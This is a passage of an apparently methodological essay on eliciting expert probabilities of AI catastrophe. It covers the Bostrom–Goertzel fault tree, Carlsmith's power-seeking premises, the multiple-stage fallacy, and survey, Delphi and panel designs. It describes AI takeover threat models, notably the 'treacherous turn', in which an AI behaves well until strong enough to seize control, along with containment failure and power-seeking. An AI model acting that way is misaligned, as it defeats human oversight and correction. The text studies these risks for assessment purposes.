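P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The same step extends the chain to any length. At each stage, the probability to multiply by is the share of futures in which the next statement is true, counting only futures in which all the earlier statements are true. If B is true only in those 300 futures, its probability across all 1,000 is 0.3, and multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 would give 0.12 when the right answer is 0.3. Multiplying unconditional probabilities works only when the statements are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others.

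For an OR gate, the assessor adds the probabilities of the two statements and subtracts the probability that both are true, which would otherwise be counted twice: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

### Bostrom and Goertzel in six statements

Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel disagree about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Bostrom set out the dangers in a 2014 book, and Goertzel criticised its main arguments in articles in 2015 and 2016. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) expresses their dispute in numbers, using a fault tree called ASI-PATH from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016).

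The top event is a global catastrophe caused by an ASI. For that to happen, the ASI must gain enough advantage to take over the world, and it must then act unsafely. Three conditions are necessary for the takeover (P1 to P3 in the table) and three for the unsafe action (P4 to P6).

| Part | Statement | Value for Bostrom | Value for Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | An AI could improve itself until it became superintelligent | 1 | 1 |
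| P2 | People create such an AI, and it starts improving itself | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| P4 | People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| P5 | The AI does not give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| P6 | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 1 | 1 |
| All six | ASI causes a global catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

P3 depends partly on whether people can detect an AI's bad values while it is still weak enough to stop. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI of middling intelligence realises that people would reprogram it if they knew what it wanted, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Goertzel replies that keeping up a web of lies is complicated, and that an AI would probably misbehave before it had learned that people disapprove or how to hide its misbehaviour. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".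 They put the two men only 0.1 apart on P3, because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves.

P4 is about how hard it is to give an AI good values in the first place. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel grants that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but he doesn't expect the difficulty to be extraordinary, because AI systems keep getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that this difficulty should be compared with the difficulty of building an AI that could take over the world. Almost every human has tolerable values and almost none could conquer the world, which suggests that good values are easier to produce than that ability. They admit that AI minds may be too different from ours for the comparison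 to hold.

P5 concerns whether an AI that starts with bad values might acquire good ones by itself. Bostrom thinks an AI would protect its existing goals, since a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He concedes that values this abstract could be compatible with much that we would find abhorrent.

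The totals are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.513 for Bostrom and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Goertzel. All of these values are the paper's own, chosen with what it describes as little effort. The paper also calculates a combined risk by pooling the two men's values for each part and multiplying the results. It sets P1, P2 and P6 to 1 for convenience, though it says P2 should be well below 1. Bostrom's 0.51 is therefore best read as a conditional credence, the risk if people build a self-improving AI and nothing deters it. If both men gave P2 a probability of 0.2, the totals would fall to about 0.10 and 0.02. Bostrom's would still be about five times Goertzel's, but the gap would shrink from 41 percentage points to 8.

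Baum and colleagues at one point define P3 as the probability that the AI "is contained", but everywhere else they use it as the probability that containment fails, which is how Barrett and Baum worded it. This slip is easy to make when a list mixes successes and failures. A reader who followed the definition would change Bostrom's 0.6 to 0.4 and get a total of 0.34. Goertzel's total would stay the same, because his P3 would be 0.5 under either reading. The slip would therefore remove nearly half of the disagreement between them without any sign of a mistake in the arithmetic.

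The tree also has gaps. The paper mentions that if AI values converge, as Goertzel suggests, an AI with good values could also drift towards bad ones. But in ASI-PATH, a catastrophe requires people to have failed to give the AI safe goals, so the tree leaves out any catastrophe caused by an AI that started out safe and drifted. Some of the statements also depend on each other. Cutting an AI off from the outside world should make containment more likely to succeed, but it might give the AI fewer chances to learn human values, which would raise P4. An expert has to assume the same degree of isolation when judging both statements.

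### Carlsmith's six premises and how others rated them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the risk more thoroughly, into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises are about "APS systems", meaning AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain by having power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

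| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
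| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability depends heavily on what has already been supposed. Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise would look high by itself, but someone who has already supposed that unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones, look attractive and would be very useful should expect somebody to deploy them. He gave the fifth premise a lower probability, 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the disempowerment of humanity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

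Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and rate the premises. It also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect ratings from superforecasters, and Carlsmith (2023) reported them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The next table gives these ratings as percentages, ordered by the overall estimate. It leaves out one anonymous reviewer who skipped a premise and may have misread another.

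| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
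| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median), May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

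The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of more than three million, but I think the two reviewers who estimated 2% best show why decomposition is useful.

The philosopher David Wallace doubted that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but was nearly sure that the systems would do serious damage if the earlier premises held. The software engineer thought almost the reverse. The two would have appeared to agree if they had been asked only for an overall figure.

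The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. They expected powerful and hard-to-align systems but also expected people to contain the damage. They gave the last premise 40%, but whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. Carlsmith gave that as one reason for not deferring to them on that premise. All these ratings date from 2023 or earlier, so the same people might answer differently now, especially on the first two premises.

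### Why long chains can give answers that are too low

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave the whole argument 65%. Critics of long chains would expect gaps like these.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable,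 and the more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the rest.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. It has three statements: developers fail to make their AI safe, companies deploy it anyway, and governments fail to limit the damage. Each statement has a probability of 0.1 if people take the danger seriously and 0.9 if they don't. The two cases are equally likely, and the statements are independent within each case.

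Each statement then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the chance that all three are true is 0.9³ = 0.729 in the careless case and 0.1³ = 0.001 in the careful one. The average is 0.365, nearly three times as much. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer. If the first statement is true, the careless case is 90% likely, so the second has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first two are true, the third has a probability of about 0.89, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is 0.365. With six statements of this kind, multiplying the overall probabilities gives 1.6%, while the correct answer is 27%.

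People who know the rule can still get this wrong, because supposing that something surprising has happened changes our beliefs less than seeing it happen. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, an assumption they say is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a model grows, since 5 quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and 10 quantities form 45.

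Nate Soares of MIRI raised a second problem in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they choose probabilities near the middle. Multiplying six steps at 50% each gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures and worried that the format had largely produced that estimate.

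Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version. He gave the premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. That is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to his six-premise answer and wanted the two to be consistent. Soares's ratings are more informative. He got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six, and thought both were too low. His two results differed by only 8 points, whereas he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart on the three-premise version, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps.

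Soares also proposed building a chain for the opposite conclusion. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%, although the same person might have accepted Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe. Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions, since a short time to prepare might be enough if alignment is easy. The exercise is still a good check, because an expert whose two chains conflict has to revise at least one of them.

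### The case for splitting anyway

The product rule is still correct despite these problems, and a single overall guess can hide errors too. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Someone who judged that as one event might not notice how many unlikely things it requires. He argues that if a common cause links several premises, the assessor should make that cause a separate premise. In the invented example, the assessor would first ask whether people will take the danger seriously, then estimate the other probabilities both if they do and if they don't.

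It is less clear what the common cause would be in Carlsmith's argument. He suggested very rapid AI progress or general incompetence in society's response, but he saw little reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives. Another candidate was that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. This is a legitimate link between credences, because if the pessimists turned out to be right about three contested premises, we would have a reason to trust them more on the fourth, even if the events were unrelated.

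In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and had wanted the answer to be high. He pointed out that two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails, and that businesses successfully use this one to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. But those businesses can count how many customers reach each step, and nobody has comparable data on the steps to an AI catastrophe, so their success is little evidence that Carlsmith's numbers are accurate.

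The gap in the superforecasters' figures may come from the use of medians, even if nobody reasoned badly. Suppose three forecasters rate two premises at 10% and 100%, 100% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's numbers gives totals of 10%, 10% and 1%, with a median of 10%. But the median for each premise is also 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. An assessor should therefore multiply each person's numbers separately before looking for a dependence error. Kokotajlo's gap is better evidence of such an error because it comes from a single person, though it could also reflect routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

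### Missing routes and unpacked cases

A chain gives the probability of one route to disaster, so it is a lower bound on the total. Carlsmith acknowledged this, noting that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if it didn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excluded catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

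How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is when at least one premise is false. With Carlsmith's original numbers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is false. If a catastrophe happened in 1% of those cases, the overall risk would rise from about 5% to 6%, but if it happened in 10%, the risk would rise to nearly 15%. The assessor can ask directly, "If at least one of these statements is false, how likely is a catastrophe?"

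Listing the other routes one by one can cause the opposite error, because splitting an event into cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise its judged probability. Kaufman describes a person who gives a 50% chance to their country going to war, and also 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. These answers are inconsistent unless the two wars would always happen together. His own first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" reasons for failure that they added up to 75%.

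*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same point to arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of ten mutually exclusive ways by one percentage point, the total will be ten points too high. A mild form of this may have occurred in the AI Impacts survey, where researchers gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI advances in general. The assessor can guard against this by asking for the overall probability first, then for the separate cases, and showing the expert any mismatch.

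### What makes a good set of statements

Each statement should be clear enough that two people who rate it are judging the same thing. Carlsmith warned that his premises weren't precise enough for a proper forecast, and the superforecasters' answers suggest that this mattered. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070 but gave AGI only 40%. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap. It also helps to word every statement so that the catastrophe is more likely if it's true, and to write "containment fails" in full wherever the label P3 alone might mislead.

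A statement should also cover only one thing. "Containment fails" combines how fast an AI improves, whether people notice its bad values and how well they have isolated it, and Bostrom and Goertzel might disagree about only one of these. Carlsmith's uncertainty about his third premise was partly about how hard it is to make an AI safe and partly about whether an unsafe one would still look attractive to deploy. A reviewer who answers 40% might be worried about either. But splitting such statements has to stop somewhere, because each extra step adds another conditional probability to misjudge. If an expert sets each of six probabilities at 90% of its correct value, their product will be 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of what it should be.

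Finally, the experts should disagree about the statement. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* belongs to a project that builds its model from the main hypotheses and cruxes in the debate, which are a sensible place to start looking for such statements. A statement that everyone rates at 0.9 cannot explain why their totals differ, so there is little point in splitting it, but it still has to stay in the calculation. In the Bostrom and Goertzel model, if both men would give P2 a probability of 0.2, leaving it out does not harm the comparison but makes both of their risks look five times as high.

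## Choosing the experts and collecting their judgements

Once the statements are ready, the assessor chooses which experts to ask and how to ask them, usually through a one-off survey, a set of interviews, a Delphi study or a standing panel. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Members of a standing panel answer new questions at regular intervals, sometimes for years. With any of these methods, the results depend heavily on who agrees to take part.

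### Who ends up answering

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked the people attending for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5%. The summit question covered every cause, not just AI, which should have raised the answers a little. The guest list probably raised them more, because the organisers invited leaders in AI safety and related fields, who tend to give high estimates.

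One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have the data to show it. An assessor can avoid this argument by collecting answers before sending out any reading material.

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard came to hear Nate Soares present the case of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, their median estimate of existential risk from AI was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, reports that people who knew little about the subject started with roughly the same estimates as people who knew a lot. In Field's survey of 111 people, by contrast,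 the least familiar were also the least worried. People who had heard little about AI risk and weren't worried by it probably didn't attend the Harvard event.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the surveys both before and after the event. Of those 89, about 51 had put the risk at 40% or more beforehand. The true share among all attendees could be anywhere from 28% (51/180), if everyone else would have given a lower figure, to 79%, if everyone else would have said 40% or more. It is probably nearer the middle of that range, but a statistical test on the 89 cannot establish that.

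Non-response can also bias larger surveys. Suppose an assessor invites 100 experts, and the 20 who reply give an average estimate of 20%. If the other 80 would have averaged 5%, the average for all 100 is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, so a gap of this size is possible in principle. The assessor can look for one by comparing respondents and non-respondents on known facts, such as employer and publications, or by following up with a few randomly chosen non-respondents until they answer.

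Open invitations are worse, because nobody knows how many people saw them without responding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that when the group AI Digest invited forecasts of AI progress in 2025, the respondents tended to be junior, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to think the risk was high.

How much a skewed sample matters depends on what the assessor wants to find out. To report what AI researchers think on average, the assessor needs a random sample and a high response rate. To find out why experts disagree, the assessor only needs capable people from every camp, and a random sample might miss a small camp with good arguments.

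### The one-off survey

In a one-off survey, the assessor makes a list of experts, sends everyone the same questions, and publishes a summary of the replies. This is the easiest way to reach thousands of people. The 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey spent about sixteen minutes each, or roughly 740 hours in total, and the researchers did not have to be present. The large sample also let the researchers compare different wordings of the same question.

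The main weakness of surveys is that nobody can ask respondents what they meant, so a misread question looks the same as an unusual opinion. Surveys also become outdated, and repeating one with a new sample doesn't fully solve that. If the median rises from 5% to 8% between two surveys, people may have changed their minds, or worried people may have made up more of the second sample.

### What interviews add

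Interviews allow follow-up questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI will take over AI research, and whether that would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of fourteen questions, with follow-ups where an answer was unclear.

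Twenty of the 25 experts called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. But in conversation, most of those at leading companies described a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. A questionnaire that produced only the first two figures might have led a reader to conclude that the group largely agreed.

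Fifteen people, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both. A question about "AI research" alone would have combined skills that the experts judged separately. Interviewing a few people is therefore a good way to find out where to split the statements before finalising them.

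The interviews also suggest reasons for a person's number that have little to do with the arguments. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics are expected to criticise and seem ignorant if they don't. Employees of leading companies said their bosses encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, and some pointed out that strong believers leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics said that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

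Readers can't tell from a probability alone why an expert gave it. A professor who says 1% may have a good counterargument, may remember decades of broken promises about AI, or may not want to look foolish. An employee who says 30% may have seen rapid progress firsthand or may have taken the job because they already believed in it.

The 25 conversations took only about 20 hours of the experts' time, but conducting them, transcribing them and sorting the answers into categories took a lot of work. Field devised the categories alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. An AI system, Claude, classified people's positions for the charts.

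An interviewer can also steer the conversation. Field and colleagues' script mentioned *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before asking participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts, some of them from an AI safety training programme. To offset this, the researchers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. They do not claim that the view held by 20 of the participants is equally common among AI researchers in general.

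### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study lets experts respond to one another without meeting. The assessor collects private answers and reasons, removes the names, shows everyone a summary, and asks the same questions again. Researchers use it when data are scarce, hoping that experts will correct misunderstandings and learn from arguments they hadn't considered.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest Delphi study of AI risk, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. The team tracked 826 direct invitations and referrals, which led to 163 completed surveys (20%). The other 109 participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Most participants lived in Europe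 or North America, and only nine reported working for a leading AI company.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After each round, participants could see charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous written reasons, and a summary of those reasons, and could then change their answers. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and participants rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

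For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top three levels, with two of the ten kinds of harm that the scale covered, were:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

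A loss of $50 billion does not fit any of these levels. The threshold for a catastrophic loss was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the questions found it too low because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised the threshold and knowingly left the gap. Intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, could also count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, so two experts who gave the same percentage could have had very different disasters in mind.

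Experts judged each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The next table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new precautions | 95% interval | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
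| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the average was about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them. All these figures are means, not medians. The intervals show only how much the mean might have changed if different experts had been drawn from the same pool, not how uncertain the experts were or how far the whole pool might be mistaken.

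The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the separate estimates alone, because it depends on how the risks are related. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all depended on the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks, since they didn't ask for the combined probability and expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two rows.

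The team lists as a possible source of bias that specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. The results for excessive reliance on AI suggest the opposite. It came eighth out of 24 when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, but the people who knew that subject put it only twentieth for severity.

### How far the answers moved and where they stayed apart

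A Delphi study differs from a survey by having repeated rounds, so it would be useful to know how much the experts' answers changed between them. Saeri and colleagues report the final answers but give no figure for this change, though others could calculate one from their published data. A small change would not necessarily mean that the experts had firm views, because the team filled in their earlier answers in advance to save them time, which made keeping those answers the easiest option.

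Dropouts make changes in the group's estimates harder to interpret. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. Suppose seven people in a group of ten put a risk at 5% and three put it at 40%, for an average of 15.5%. If two of those three drop out, the average falls to 9.4% and the group appears to agree more, although nobody has changed their mind. An assessor should therefore measure changes using only the people who answered in every round.

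The experts' final estimates differed most on the probability of the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks like cybercrime, where estimates can start from past losses. One reason, shown in the written comments on misaligned AI, is that some experts denied that AI systems have goals of their own, while others thought that capable systems could mount long cyberattacks on infrastructure by 2030. Neither group could tell from the average of their answers where the other had gone wrong.

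Experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough experts chose the median itself. By this standard, experts agreed on 81% of the cases in which the median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those in which it was "moderately vulnerable". More evidence could settle some disagreements about vulnerability, but another round of feedback is unlikely to settle disagreements about responsibility that come from differing values.

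### The standing panel

A standing panel takes more work to maintain because the assessor has to retain the same people for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP began in the summer of 2025 and is meant to last three years. About once a month, its members forecast the progress and effects of AI and explain their answers in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a group of 339 experts and analyses 1.7 million words of explanations from them and other panel members. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

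The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts replied to the second survey, or "wave": 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This mixture helps keep any one profession's outlook from dominating the panel. But if the proportions changed, for example because economists dropped out, the median could change even if none of the remaining experts had changed their minds.

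The best use of a panel is to ask the same people the same question again. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about how important AI will have been by 2040. The question used Nate Silver's scale, which compares technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Panel members gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate each person's expected level.

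The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

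Some of the 74% may have changed their minds substantially during these nine months of rapid progress in AI, because a point is a large distance on this scale. Someone could go from expecting AI to matter about as much as credit cards to expecting it to matter as much as electricity, and still be in this group. Some of the 26% who moved further may not have changed their minds, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice to a difficult question. Repeating the question to a few members after two weeks would show how much of the movement is noise.

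The scale measures importance, whether good or bad, so the result doesn't directly show how stable anyone's p(doom) is. To measure that, the institute would have to repeat the catastrophe questions from the ninth wave, which it ran in May and June 2026. The experts' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, without any assumption about the speed of AI progress.

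These figures are far below the Delphi averages, mostly because the panel was judging a much larger disaster. The panel's forecast for a smaller one is easier to compare. It gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, if such an event happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Treating those medians as one person's answers gives 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%, by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, with the same financial threshold but a far higher one for deaths. They also counted intangible harms, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of experts may explain the rest, since the Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk and many of the panel's members study other things.

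A panel also lets the assessor compare one person's answers on different subjects. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, members forecast the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In the previous wave, the median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. By matching each member's answers across the two waves, the institute could check whether those who expect the largest benefits also see the smallest risks.

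### Where a panel goes wrong

Even monthly forecasts can become outdated quickly. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Such errors help an assessor who plans to weight experts by their track record, but anyone who quotes an old median as current expert opinion may be wrong.

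A faulty question can also go unnoticed. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These can be quite different, because an expert who is certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid" answers 23% while thinking that a majority for it is impossible. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will also answers 23%. Readers pointed out the error in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording.

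Human panels can lose members who get tired or lose interest, which isn't a problem for the panel of four AI models whose forecasts Harford described. In September 2026 the models' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times that of LEAP's experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Such a panel can answer hundreds of questions at very little cost, but the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including what human experts have published about the risk, so they may provide fewer than four independent forecasts.

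### Private estimates, reasons, discussion and revision

Human experts copy each other too. Participants in Field et al.'s interviews generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did. Colleagues may have reached the same view separately, but they also hear the same arguments at work and know which opinions would surprise people.

Suppose n experts are equally accurate on average and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, where 0 means one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 means everyone makes the same error. Averaging their answers then reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers would. For ten colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent answers. Asking a hundred such colleagues would raise it only to about 2, so the assessor would do better to find a few experts who work somewhere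 else.

Established protocols for eliciting judgements usually have four steps, each meant to prevent a different error. Experts first give a private estimate, before they can adjust it to anyone else's. In the Harvard surveys, for example, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range after an hour of talk and questions. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it, while among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If the organisers had surveyed people only at the end, they could not have separated what the audience already believed from the effect of the event.

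Experimental evidence also suggests that seeing other people's answers can do harm. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students estimated facts such as crime figures several times. Students who could see the others' estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their collective answer did not become more accurate. An assessor who saw only the final estimates would have mistaken their agreement for a well-founded consensus.

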